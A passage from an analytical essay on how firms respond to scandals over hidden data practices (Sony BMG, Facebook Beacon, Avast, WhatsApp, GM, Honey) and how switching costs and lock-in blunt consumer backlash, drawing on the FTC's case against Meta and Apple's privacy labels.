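| Avast, 2020 | Antivirus software collected browsing records for sale | A security researcher, then two news sites | Shares fell 13% in a day; no count of users | Closed the subsidiary three days after the news reports | Yes |
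| WhatsApp, 2021 | Data sharing with Facebook that few users had noticed | WhatsApp's own notice | Downloads down by perhaps a fifth; few uninstalled | Postponed its new terms after 11 days | No; the terms took effect in May 2021 |
| General Motors, 2024 | Driving data reached insurers | *The New York Times* | No count | Cut off two data brokers within two weeks, ended the program in just over six | Yes, so far |
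| Honey, from 2024 | A coupon tool took commissions that others had earned | A YouTuber | 7 to 8 million of 20 million Chrome users | Turned off the most disputed code after 13 months | Partly |

### Four quick retreats

In late October 2005, the Windows expert Mark Russinovich ran a routine security scan on his computer and found a rootkit, software designed to hide itself from the machine's owner. Felten and Halderman report in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* that he traced it to a Sony BMG music CD. The rootkit hid a program that stopped buyers from making more than three copies of the disc. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* reported that buyers had to accept a license that mentioned copy protection but not the rootkit. MIT Technology Review (2006) describes the scandal's long aftermath.

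Sony BMG soon faced lawsuits, and at least one security company classified the software on the discs as malicious. Sony BMG stopped making the discs within two weeks and then recalled them. Russinovich wrote that Sony had "capitulated almost entirely", though without admitting blame. Sony BMG did not bring the rootkit back, and record companies largely gave up copy-protecting CDs within a few years.

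In November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, a program that showed users' friends what those users did on other websites, including what they bought, unless the users went through a laborious opt-out. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it (Boulton, 2007, *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon*). Facebook had over 50 million users, so roughly one in a thousand signed. Overstock, Coca-Cola and Travelocity withdrew from the program (Infopackets, *Facebook's Mea Culpa*).

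Facebook made Beacon opt-in at the end of November 2007. Programmers then found that partner websites still sent Facebook data about people who had not opted in, according to Salon's *Facebook finally lets users turn off privacy-invading ads* (2007). On December 5 Zuckerberg apologized in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) and added an off switch. The switch did not stop the websites from sending data, and Facebook promised only not to store what it received. It closed Beacon in 2009 while settling a lawsuit.

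The antivirus company Avast told customers that its software would "shield your privacy". The FTC later alleged that from 2014 to 2020, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold browsing records the software had collected. The security researcher Wladimir Palant drew attention to the collection in late 2019, and Avast had to cut it back to comply with the rules of the browser makers' extension stores. Palant (2020) at first thought Avast had given up the data entirely, but learned a week later that it would still supply Jumpshot with data from users of its free antivirus program who opted in.

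That compromise lasted about two weeks. On January 27, 2020, the news sites PCMag and Motherboard reported that Jumpshot's supposedly anonymous records were easy to tie to particular people, and on January 30 Avast (2020) announced that it would close the subsidiary. The Czech data protection authority announced its investigation only afterward, according to Fortune (2020). The Express Tribune reports that Avast's shares fell 13% on the day it announced the closure, and that closing Jumpshot would cost $15 million to $25 million. The fall is a poor measure of customers' anger, because investors had also just lost Jumpshot's future earnings. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising.

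General Motors (GM) collected location and driving data, such as how often a driver braked hard, through a feature called Smart Driver. The data brokers LexisNexis and Verisk passed information on to insurers. The FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading enrollment process. Many drivers found out only when their premiums rose or their insurer canceled their policy, according to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. GM is the only one of the six cases in which ordinary customers could feel the harm, although they could not identify its source until *The New York Times* explained it in March 2024.

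GM stopped sharing data with the brokers within two weeks of the article (IAPP's *General Motors halts data broker sharing* (2024)). It ended Smart Driver on April 24, after weeks of complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Ends OnStar Driver Safety Program After Privacy Complaints* (2024). GM (2025) attributed the decision to "customer feedback". It probably meant complaints rather than lost customers, since few people replace a car over a data setting, and GM's American sales rose in 2024.

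The FTC's case came after GM had stopped selling driver data, so part of the settlement was moot, as Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal* notes. But GM could have resumed the sales once the public lost interest, and the settlement bars it from doing so for five years, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

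### WhatsApp: millions of downloads, few departures

On January 4, 2021, WhatsApp used a pop-up notice to tell users to accept new terms by February 8 or lose their accounts. The notice angered people, many of whom concluded that the app was about to start sharing their data with its owner, Facebook. WhatsApp had already been giving Facebook access to phone numbers and usage records since 2016, as EFF pointed out, and neither company could read users' messages. Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp reverses course, will not limit app functionality* (2021) also describes the confusion, but it presents the new terms as adding some data sharing, which WhatsApp denied.

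The research firm Sensor Tower estimated how many people downloaded WhatsApp and its two main rivals. The weekly figures come from This Is Lancashire and the rest from Chan (2021), *WhatsApp Rivals See Nearly 1,200% Growth Ahead of Privacy Policy Deadline*.

| Downloads (millions) | Signal | Telegram | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before January 5, 2021 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| January 5 to 12 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 10.6 |
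| All of January | 50.6 | 63.5 | – |
| April | 2.8 | 26.2 | – |
| January to April | 64.6 | 161 | 172.3 |
| Change on January to April 2020 | +1,192% | +98% | −43% |

The 43% fall exaggerates the damage to WhatsApp, because its downloads had already dropped from 76.5 million in March 2020 to 55.2 million in April, early in the pandemic. If they had continued at April's rate, WhatsApp would have had about 221 million downloads in the first four months of 2021. The actual total was 22% lower, which is close to the 17% drop in the first week of the uproar.

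Some people downloaded WhatsApp's rivals for reasons other than anger at WhatsApp. Fortune (2021) mentions two other causes: the suppression of far-right content after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, and a tweet by Elon Musk the next day that read "Use Signal". The surge faded quickly. Signal's downloads fell by 86% in February. By April they were still double their level a year earlier, but Telegram's were slightly below theirs.

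WhatsApp's downloads stayed low for longer. Appfigures' *WhatsApp's Multi-Year Download Decline Finally Stopped* (2023) estimates that downloads halved between January 2020 and January 2023, and that as many as 50 million potential users may have gone to competitors. The 50 million figure is probably an upper limit, because the decline began a year before the notice and an app with two billion users eventually has few new people left to sign up.

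Downloads of rival apps don't measure how many people left WhatsApp. The researchers Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose asked WhatsApp users what they had done. According to Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, 26% had wanted to switch because of the update and about a quarter of those succeeded, but only 0.5% of all those asked uninstalled WhatsApp. Most of the people who switched therefore still had the app on their phones.

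WhatsApp retreated three times, but only slightly each time. On January 15, at the height of the surge, it moved the deadline for accepting the new terms to May 15 but did not withdraw them (*Giving More Time For Our Recent Update*, 2021). In early May it dropped the threat to delete accounts, but warned that people who refused would gradually lose functions. By then most users who had seen the terms had accepted them, a spokesperson told iMore (*WhatsApp says it won't delete accounts that don't accept privacy changes*). The terms took effect on May 15. Later that month, after talks with governments and privacy experts, WhatsApp also dropped the threat to limit functions, according to The Next Web (2021).

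The first postponement is the best evidence in these cases that a firm reacted to users moving to other apps, because it came 11 days after the notice, before regulators had done much. But the delay required little of WhatsApp, and changing the data sharing itself took five more years and action by a regulator. India's competition authority opened an investigation in March 2021 and imposed a penalty of about $25 million in November 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer. In early 2026, WhatsApp told India's Supreme Court that it would comply with an order to give Indian users more say over sharing with other Meta companies (Thyagarajan, in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order*). It promised to comply by March 16, but its main appeals continued, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*.

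### Honey: the largest counted loss of users

In December 2024 a YouTuber known as MegaLag showed that Honey, a free browser extension that looks for coupons at checkout, was collecting commissions that would otherwise have gone to YouTubers who recommended products. A YouTuber's product link usually carries a code that identifies them, which is saved in a cookie, a small file in the shopper's browser. If the shopper buys something, the shop pays a commission to whoever's code arrived last, and Honey substituted its own code at the last moment. MegaLag also accused Honey of withholding better coupons at the request of shops while promising users the best ones.

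PayPal, which had bought Honey for about $4 billion in 2020, replied that it followed industry rules, including payment for the last click, according to Fortune (2024). Google publishes a rounded count of each Chrome extension's users, so outsiders could track how many Honey had afterward. The counts come from 9to5Google's *Honey has lost 8 million Chrome users in the past year*, its earlier *Honey has now lost 4 million Chrome users* (2025), the Chrome Web Store's *PayPal Honey* listing, PPC Land (2026) and ChromeBoard's *Honey Automated Coupons R*.

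| Date | Honey users on Chrome (millions) |
|---|---|
| Before the video | 20 |
| Early 2025 | 17 |
| First half of 2025 | 16 |
| July 2025 | 14 |
| December 31, 2025 | 12 |
| February 2026 | 13 |

Honey lost 40% of its Chrome users in a year. The decline then stopped, and MegaLag put the total loss at 7 million in August 2026. These counts are net of new users, and Honey had recruited many of its users by paying YouTubers to advertise it, which few YouTubers would have wanted to do after the video. Some users would have left anyway, but without figures for similar extensions, nobody can say how many. Even if half the decline was ordinary churn, the scandal reduced Honey's Chrome users by a fifth, a far larger share than Facebook or Microsoft can have lost.

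Leaving Honey was unusually easy. Users could remove it from Chrome in two clicks without losing any contacts, photographs or messages. MegaLag's video got 14 million views, according to Wccftech, and creators who had lost commissions could complain directly to audiences that included Honey's users. Those users had their own reason to complain if Honey had withheld better coupons from them.

Yet Honey kept trying to earn commissions. In March 2025 Google barred Chrome extensions from inserting their own codes without giving users a benefit, such as a discount or cashback (Soares (2025), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). According to MegaLag's later findings, which PPC Land summarizes, Honey responded by turning on cashback at nearly all its partner shops. The rate was between 0.1% and 1% at most of the shops where cashback was active, which made Honey eligible for commissions again at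 very little cost.

At the end of 2025, MegaLag and the researcher Ben Edelman published a more serious accusation. Affiliate networks, which connect shops with the people who send them customers, require an extension to "stand down" when someone else has already referred the shopper. Honey followed this rule when signs such as a new account or recent visits to a network's website suggested that the user was a tester, but often ignored it with ordinary shoppers. Volkswagen used a similar trick, with software that complied when it detected a test.

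The network Rakuten expelled Honey on January 12, 2026, cutting it off from about 2,000 shops, and PayPal turned off the disputed code the next day. Two more networks, Impact.com and Awin, imposed penalties within ten days. PayPal said that the code predated its purchase of Honey, that the company had only recently discovered it, and that the code affected less than 0.1% of traffic. MegaLag disputes the last two points. On December 18, PayPal received a request for comment that described the code, and the share of shoppers affected could have been much larger before Honey narrowed its rules.

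The eight million users Honey lost during 2025 could not have been protesting against the tester detection, because they did not know about it. Their departure did not prompt PayPal to look through Honey's code and remove the detection, but PayPal acted a day after one network expelled Honey. The number of shops working with Honey also fell, from about 35,000 to 28,000. Apple was among those that left, and by MegaLag's account it had brought Honey more shopping traffic than Honey's 27,000 smallest partners combined.

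The expulsion lasted less than four months. Edelman had predicted this in January in *Honey Hiding from Testers*, arguing that networks earn money from the extensions they police. Rakuten readmitted Honey in May 2026, after Honey adopted new software that detects when it should stand down. A lawsuit by creators may be more expensive. In June a federal judge refused to dismiss any of their claims, though she has not ruled on whether PayPal did anything wrong.

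Honey's losses did not deter Phia, an AI shopping startup that now faces similar accusations. Phia ran a hidden coupon feature from December 10, 2025, to July 7, 2026, according to *Honey lost over 7M Chrome users and 7,000 merchants after MegaLag's investigation* (Drecksler, 2026). It started the feature a year into Honey's scandal and ended it three days before Bloomberg reported the accusations. A reporter's questions are a more likely reason for the timing than departing users, because the accusations were not yet public.

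### What the reversals have in common

| Case | Working substitute | Easy removal | Cheap concession | Partner, court or regulator acting at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG | Not for the same album | No | Mostly | Lawsuits, security companies |
| Beacon | Other social networks | No | Yes | Advertisers |
| Avast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Browser makers |
| WhatsApp | Only if friends move too | The app, but not the contacts | Yes | Governments, from the spring |
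| General Motors | Not until the next car | No | Yes | Lawsuits; the FTC came later |
| Honey | Yes | Yes | No | Affiliate networks, Google |

Having a working substitute and an easy way to remove the product seems to explain how many users leave better than it explains whether the firm gives way. Honey's users had both, and Honey lost the most users but held out longest. Sony BMG gave in within two weeks, even though deleting its rootkit by hand could disable a customer's CD drive. GM's customers had already paid for their cars, which made it harder to switch.

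The cost of the concession is the explanation that best fits these cases. Firms reversed course when doing so didn't threaten their main source of income. An employee told *The New York Times* that GM earned only "low millions of dollars" a year from Smart Driver, while the company's total revenue was more than $170 billion. Avast's closure costs came to less than 3% of its annual revenue. Facebook's Beacon was only a month old. Sony BMG's recall was expensive, but the company made its money from music, not from copy protection. Honey makes its money from commissions, so giving them up would have ended the business, and no plausible loss of users would have justified that.

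Differences within a single case are more persuasive, because the firm, the scandal and the public are the same. In three such cases, the firm gave up what it could do without. WhatsApp dropped a deadline but kept its terms. Honey removed the code that evaded testers but continued to claim commissions. Amazon let users opt out of human review of their Alexa recordings but would not turn review off by default, because it needed the recordings.

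This argument risks being circular, because it's easy to call any concession cheap once a firm has made it. Avast's share price fell 13%, so investors didn't regard Jumpshot as trivial. The argument would be stronger if someone had estimated the cost of each concession before the firm decided.

Outside pressure appears in every row, but it is harder to interpret. Advertisers and affiliate networks read the same news as users, so they may have passed on users' anger without adding much pressure of their own. The Honey case suggests that they do add some, because one network achieved overnight what a year of departures had not. Partners can withdraw a lot of business in one decision, as the Dutch government could when it negotiated with Microsoft. But they also have mixed motives. According to the creators' lawsuit, Rakuten emailed PayPal about Honey's violations as early as July 2020, yet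 kept earning money from Honey for more than five years.

Regulators matter most in making a reversal last. They acted late in the Avast and GM cases, but both firms are now under orders that would make it illegal to resume the practices they dropped. WhatsApp was under no such order when it retreated in January 2021, and its terms took effect four months later.

### Cases missing from the list

All six firms are on the list because they backed down, which makes it easy to mistake a common feature for a cause. Suppose 100 firms face a scandal over hidden behavior, 80 of them have a rival offering a good substitute, and substitutes have no effect on whether a firm backs down. If ten firms back down, about eight of them will have such a rival. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that the substitutes forced them to act. About 80% of the other 90 would also have such a rival, but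 hardly anyone writes about firms that ignored their critics.

Other practices caused little stir when they became public. In April 2026, ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026) described a report by LayerX Security on 82 Chrome extensions that collected and sold data from more than 6.5 million users, much as Avast had. The extensions' privacy policies disclosed this, but many users never read them carefully. Russinovich had foreseen the problem in 2005, when he asked whether Sony's software would have become a mainstream story if the license had mentioned the software "somewhere deep within it". Edelman reports that a firm that tests shopping extensions has hundreds of violations on file, but only a few have become public scandals.

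Researchers sometimes keep a discovery private for a while. The day after Russinovich published his findings about Sony's rootkit, FitzGerald (2005) wrote in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, that he and others had known of it for about a week but were "honour bound" not to go public. If Russinovich had not found the rootkit independently, customers would have learned of it later, though probably not much later.

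Behavior that nobody discovers is missing from every list, and its extent is unknowable. The known cases suggest that hidden practices can last for years. Avast sold browsing data for about six years before it stopped. WhatsApp had shared data for more than four years before most users noticed. MegaLag dates Honey's detection of testers to 2017, eight years before he exposed it. These delays understate the typical delay, because a practice that has stayed secret for 15 years is not yet in the sample.

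## What does lock-in do to the pressure?

Honey lost 40% of its Chrome users in a year. Facebook, whose scandal got far more coverage, lost perhaps 1% of its users in the United States and Canada. One difference is that Honey's users could leave in two clicks and lose nothing. Users of most products face a switching cost, which is the money, time, data or habits they lose by moving to a rival. A user is locked in when that cost exceeds the gain from leaving.

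### What makes leaving costly

Switching is hard partly because people have to learn the new product. Someone who has used Windows for ten years would be slow on a Mac for weeks. Stored data such as photographs, messages and playlists may not move to the new product, or may move badly. Compatible devices also make switching harder, because the owner of an Echo may have bought light bulbs and a doorbell that work with Alexa. Contracts often include a fee for leaving early. Defaults are very easy to change, but many people never get around to it.

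Network effects are harder to escape. A product has them when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A new messaging app may be easy to learn, but it is useless until a user's friends join too. If everyone waits for everyone else, they all stay, even if they would all be happier elsewhere. The FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), the agency's own account of the evidence against Meta, cites a document that describes social networks as having "two stable equilibria: either everyone uses them, or no-one uses them". It also quotes an internal Meta explanation of why rivals would struggle: "you have made a big investment in your Facebook profile and network".

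Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing products at once, makes switching easier because friends don't all have to move on the same day. But it also reduces the pressure on the firm. Most of the people who switched from WhatsApp in 2021, for example, kept the app on their phones.

### When a user leaves

A user who thinks only about costs and benefits will leave if

*h* × *T* > *s* + *d* × *T*.

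Here *h* is the yearly harm from the hidden behavior as the user sees it, *T* is the number of years the user would otherwise keep the product, *s* is the one-off switching cost, and *d* is the yearly advantage of the current product over its best rival. The condition assumes that the rival doesn't behave the same way. If it does, switching avoids no harm, so users have no reason to switch.

Suppose the harm is $15 a year, the product is worth $5 a year more than its best rival apart from that harm, and each user expects to keep it for three more years. Leaving avoids $45 of harm but gives up $15 of quality, so only users with a switching cost below $30 leave. If switching costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, 30% of users leave. If everyone's switching cost is halved, the range shrinks to $0 to $50 and 60% leave.

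| Case | Highest switching cost at which a user leaves | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $30 | 30% |
| Everyone's switching cost halves | $30 | 60% |
| The rival becomes just as good | $45 | 45% |
| Users expect to keep the product for only one more year | $10 | 10% |
| Users think the harm is half as large | $7.50 | 7.5% |

In the last row, halving the perceived harm cuts departures by three-quarters, because users subtract the product's advantage from the harm before they compare the remainder with the switching cost. This is why firms work so hard to persuade people that a story was exaggerated.

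These shares apply only to users who have heard about the behavior and mind it. The hypothetical firm described earlier, with 10 million users, had to lose 7.5% of them before hidden behavior became unprofitable. In the base case, it would lose that many only if a quarter of all its users heard about the behavior and minded it. If switching costs were halved, one in eight would be enough.

In this model, users stay for one of two reasons. Some think the product's advantage outweighs the harm and would stay even if there were no switching cost. Others would rather leave, but the switching cost is too high. Only this second group is locked in. The number of active users doesn't show how many are in each group.

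### Competing for new customers, exploiting old ones

Economists have studied switching costs since the 1980s, mostly as a problem of price. Paul Klemperer showed in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) that prices in a mature market with switching costs can be as high as if the firms had colluded. But firms compete fiercely for customers early on because they expect to profit from them later. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

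Suppose a service costs $50 a year to provide, customers stay for two years, and switching costs $30. In the second year the firm can charge $80, because a customer who left for a rival charging $50 would also pay $30 to switch. Firms compete for this extra $30 by cutting the first-year price to $20. Ignoring interest, the customer still pays the $100 that two years of service cost, so lock-in changes only when the customer pays. In practice the early discount rarely offsets the later markup exactly, and Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs more often raise average prices than lower them.

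Competition for new customers can also directly protect existing ones if the firm has to treat both groups alike. Suppose a firm with one million locked-in users could earn an extra $3 a year from each by collecting more data. It also attracts 100,000 new users a year, each worth $200. If newcomers could see the data collection and 15% of them went elsewhere because of it, the firm would lose the entire $3 million gain, so the locked-in users would be protected without having to leave.

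This protection fails when newcomers cannot see the behavior, because none of them goes elsewhere and the firm keeps the $3 million. Competition may still return the money to users through lower prices or a free service, but that is poor compensation if the behavior earns the firm $3 a year from each user and does that user $15 of harm. A rival could offer to leave the data alone for $3 more, which would suit everyone, but customers cannot check whether it keeps that promise.

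The protection also weakens as a market fills up, because fewer newcomers remain to compete for. It fails if the firm can treat newcomers and existing users differently, which is easier for software than for most products. Meta showed fewer ads to newer users of Facebook and Instagram than to long-standing users, according to the FTC, and one of Meta's expert witnesses conceded that the number of ads varied in this way. The FTC says this was because long-standing users were less likely to cut back their use, as the theory predicts.

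### Did Facebook's users stay because they had to?

The most thorough argument about lock-in and backlash took place in the FTC's antitrust case against Meta. The agency claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and counted only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe as rivals. Part of its evidence was that users stayed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal despite their anger, which the FTC took to mean they had nowhere else to go.

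The judge disagreed in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that the surveys mostly tracked news coverage and so revealed little about Facebook's quality. It also found that users had plenty of alternatives.

The first of these findings seems too strong where privacy is concerned. In August 2016, 19 months before the scandal, Meta's researchers reported that privacy was the "single biggest detractor" in the surveys. The FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025) adds that Meta's head of survey research admitted under questioning that people's experience of the product affects the scores. Users also usually learn about hidden behavior from the news, so a survey that follows news coverage is a fairly good measure of backlash, even if it may be a bad measure of an app's quality.

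The finding on alternatives rests on better evidence. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. He paid a random group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over the next four weeks. They cut their time by about two-thirds. Those paid to avoid Facebook moved the largest share of that time to YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. The judge called this the single best evidence of what users consider alternatives.

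List's experiment is much weaker evidence about leaving Facebook. Nobody had to close an account or give up friends and photographs, so nobody faced the switching costs. The payment was also far larger than the value most people would put on the harm from a privacy scandal. For someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, a harm of $15 a year comes to about 8 cents an hour, and List paid roughly 50 times that. The experiment shows that people can easily replace an hour on Facebook when they have a good reason to, but not how many would leave for good over a smaller one.

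The FTC objected that the participants knew when the payments would end. It also objected that the largest share of the time they cut did not go to any other online service, which it took to mean that Facebook had no real substitute. The second objection hardly matters for market discipline, since Meta loses the same advertising whether someone opens TikTok or goes offline.

Evidence over a longer period comes from India, which banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while usage in a weighted average of comparison countries had not changed. So the two apps compete for time. But TikTok reached the United States only in 2018, and the judge accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may still have been a separate market in 2020. The main experimental evidence for 2018 is a 90-minute YouTube outage that October, when time spent on Facebook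 rose by 7%. The ruling is therefore a much better guide to what an angry user could do in 2025 than in the spring of 2018.

The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to revive its claims, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favors stronger enforcement, objected to the weight the judge gave to Meta's experiments.

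A group of Professors of Economics (2026) accused the judge of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers. Customers would then switch to other products if the price rose again, so the monopolist appears to have competitors, but only because its price is already so high. Facebook is free, so the equivalent of a high price is a worse product, with more ads or less privacy, for example. If Meta had already made Facebook as bad as users would tolerate, List's participants would have been unusually ready to try something else.

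The FTC had raised the same objection before the ruling, and the judge had rejected it. The judge thought the fallacy could not explain what people did during outages, and that ads barely affected behavior anyway, since users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook. The professors read the same 7% as a sign of market power, because it means Meta can fill the feed with ads and lose very little usage. Both readings fit, since people may put up with ads because they have nowhere better to go or because they don't much mind them. The reaction to Cambridge Analytica is ambiguous in the same way.

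### Telling lock-in from indifference

One way to test whether lock-in kept angry users on Facebook is to check whether they used it less. Lock-in stops users from closing their accounts, but they can still scroll for ten minutes less without losing anything. Meta's internal study found no consistent sign that unhappier users cut back. That counts somewhat against the FTC, but it isn't decisive, because using Facebook less does little to protect data the company already has. Users who only wanted privacy might have seen no point in cutting back, even though users who wanted to punish the company would have done so.

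A second test is whether a scandal puts off new users, who have little or nothing to lose by choosing a rival. If it does while existing users stay, lock-in is the likelier explanation. If it puts off neither group, people probably don't care much. WhatsApp fits the first pattern, since its downloads fell in early 2021 while hardly anyone uninstalled it. The most direct evidence of lock-in in any of these cases comes from the Aarhus survey, where about three-quarters of the 26% who had wanted to switch had not managed to, so roughly one user in five stayed unwillingly.

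Researchers can also check whether users objected in ways that were easier than leaving. Windows users who chose to send less data far outnumbered those who left, so many who stayed evidently had a preference about telemetry. But a preference that someone will express with one click may be too weak to make them switch, even if switching is fairly easy.

The best test would make leaving easier for a random half of users just after a revelation, for example by moving their photographs and contacts to a rival. If that half left in much larger numbers than the other half, lock-in had been keeping them. If hardly anyone took up the offer, they were content or indifferent. Portability rules, which require firms to let users take their data elsewhere, come close to this test, but they usually apply to everyone at once and leave no comparison group.

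Nobody has run such a test for Facebook in 2018, but both explanations were probably true of different users. Most did not mind enough to change anything, and a minority of unknown size minded but would have lost too much by leaving.

### Coming to terms with a product

Lock-in may also change how angry people are. Schlackl and colleagues followed their survey of Facebook users with an experiment in which 653 people imagined belonging to an invented network, SocialNet. Half read that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they had posted a lot there. The others read that their friends were spread over several networks and that they had posted little. Everyone then read a notice, modeled on Facebook's, saying that their data had been taken.

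The locked-in group judged the network more favorably. Their intention to keep using it was 1.21 points higher than the other group's, their trust was 0.45 points higher, and their feeling of violation was 0.43 points lower. They also reported more inner conflict. The researchers attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion. Someone who dislikes a network but cannot leave it may relieve the discomfort by deciding that the network isn't so bad.

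If that is right, lock-in weakens backlash by raising *s*, the difficulty of leaving, and by lowering *h*, the harm users perceive. Surveys of locked-in users would then understate how much the behavior hurt them.

But the researchers measured attitudes only after the notice. People who imagine a network full of their friends and photographs would probably have liked it better than the other group did even before the notice, so the gap between the groups may not be a reaction to the breach. The conflict that participants reported is better evidence for dissonance, though it too comes from people playing a role.

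In the second survey, three or ten days later, the researchers told participants to imagine that a week or six months had passed. The feeling of violation had fallen by 0.25 points in the group that could easily leave the network and had barely changed in the locked-in group. The researchers suggest that people who could easily leave noticed they were still using the network and concluded that they couldn't have been very upset. A firm whose customers can leave easily may thus have less to fear after the first days of a scandal.

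### Networks that users would rather not have

People can also be trapped in a product they would pay to keep. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students stayed on. An economist would normally conclude that the apps made students better off by about that much.

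The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of the other students at their university as well. On average, students were willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if nobody had the app. Much of the $59 therefore reflected students' reluctance to be the only one missing out rather than how much they enjoyed TikTok.

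This penalty for being absent makes the current product's advantage, *d*, look large in the exit condition. The penalty disappears if everyone leaves together, but no single user can arrange that. So even if most users want to be rid of a product, they may keep using it, and the company will see only healthy usage figures.

The experiment didn't test reactions to hidden behavior, and students may want everyone off TikTok because it wastes their time rather than because of its data practices. Four weeks is short, and college students probably care more than most people about what their peers do. People also have little practice pricing a whole campus going offline. The dollar amounts are therefore rough, but the shift from wanting to be paid to being willing to pay is large enough to take seriously.

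Lock-in may be weaker on Facebook today than it was in 2018. By early 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta stresses the decline in friends' posts in its response to the FTC's appeal. Someone who mostly watches videos by strangers can find similar ones elsewhere without persuading any friends to move.

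### Did Facebook's privacy get worse as its rivals disappeared?

If lock-in and a lack of rivals protect a firm from punishment, we would expect it to treat users worse as its rivals fail. Dina Srinivasan argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook did this. In its early years, Facebook competed with MySpace, then a much larger network, partly by promising more privacy. When users revolted against Beacon in 2007, Facebook backed down. After 2010, many websites added its "Like" button, which could send Facebook data about their visitors, and the company said it was not using this data to target ads. In June 2014, when MySpace had collapsed and Google's rival network, Google+, was failing, Facebook announced that it would start using the data for that purpose.

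Srinivasan concludes that users never came to accept the surveillance they had once refused, and that Facebook imposed it when they no longer had a choice. On this view, a monopolist with a free product takes users' privacy instead of their money. Facebook users have made a similar claim in a lawsuit, arguing that a monopoly let the company take their data without paying for it, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

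The FTC found some evidence from inside Facebook to support the argument. When Google+ appeared in 2011, Facebook's staff went into a "lockdown" to improve the product, and some new features were meant "to combat a product gap in privacy". Competition apparently made Facebook offer more privacy for a time.

But other factors could explain the timing. Facebook went public in 2012 and came under pressure to earn more from each user. Tracking also became more valuable as advertising technology improved, and firms with many competitors adopted it too. Avast, for example, competed in a crowded antivirus market and sold its users' browsing records.

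Facebook's treatment of outside apps is harder for the theory to explain. The company let apps collect data about users' friends while it still had serious rivals, and it announced the end of that access in April 2014, two months before it expanded its own tracking. If weak competition were the only cause, users' privacy from outside apps and their privacy from Facebook should have worsened together. But a company that makes money from data has a reason to keep that data from outsiders, so both decisions may have served Facebook's interests.

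Google+ was best known for letting people choose which of their contacts saw each post. Users can see and compare that feature, but they can't easily see what a "Like" button reports about them. Competition is therefore more likely to improve privacy from other users than privacy from the company. When TikTok later became a serious threat, Meta responded with Reels, its own short videos, on which it spent about $4 billion in 2024. Srinivasan may well be right that a lack of rivals made tracking safer for Facebook, but more rivals would not necessarily have stopped the tracking.

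### Complaining when leaving costs too much

Lock-in makes it harder for users to leave a product but no harder to complain about it, so more unhappy users complain and fewer leave. Public anger is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a firm will lose. Managers also give complaints less weight when they know the people complaining will stay.

Complaints can still work when customers are locked in, if they reach someone who isn't. Political parties wrote to the French regulator about Windows 10, and the regulator could threaten Microsoft with penalties whether or not customers switched to a Mac. Facebook's users couldn't easily take their friends elsewhere in 2018, but Congress could summon Zuckerberg and advertisers could pause their campaigns. Complaints can also warn people who haven't bought yet. After the 2019 revelations, more non-owners gave "always listening" as a reason to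 avoid smart speakers, while owners changed their behavior little.

A firm may also give in because it loses little by doing so, as GM did over Smart Driver. Locked-in users are much less likely to change something the firm depends on, unless a regulator, a court or a large business partner takes up their complaint.

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included abolishing this system. About 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result would have required some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes.

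## Does disclosure or easier switching make customers respond more?

Fewer than one user in a thousand took part in Facebook's 2012 vote. The rest may not have cared, may not have heard about it, or may have found voting too much trouble. Most of the cases so far are ambiguous in the same way. These explanations are easier to separate when what users know, or how easily they can act, changes while the product stays the same. Apple changed both on the iPhone within five months, and telephone regulators had earlier made it easier for customers to leave their phone company.

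### Labels in the app store

Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a standard privacy label that lists what data an app collects and why. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, Bian, Ma and Tang (2023) compared the iPhone versions of about 10,000 popular apps with their Android versions, which had no label. A bad review or a lockdown should affect both versions, so the comparison rules out most other causes. After an app published its label, its weekly iPhone downloads fell by 14% relative to Android, and its revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%.

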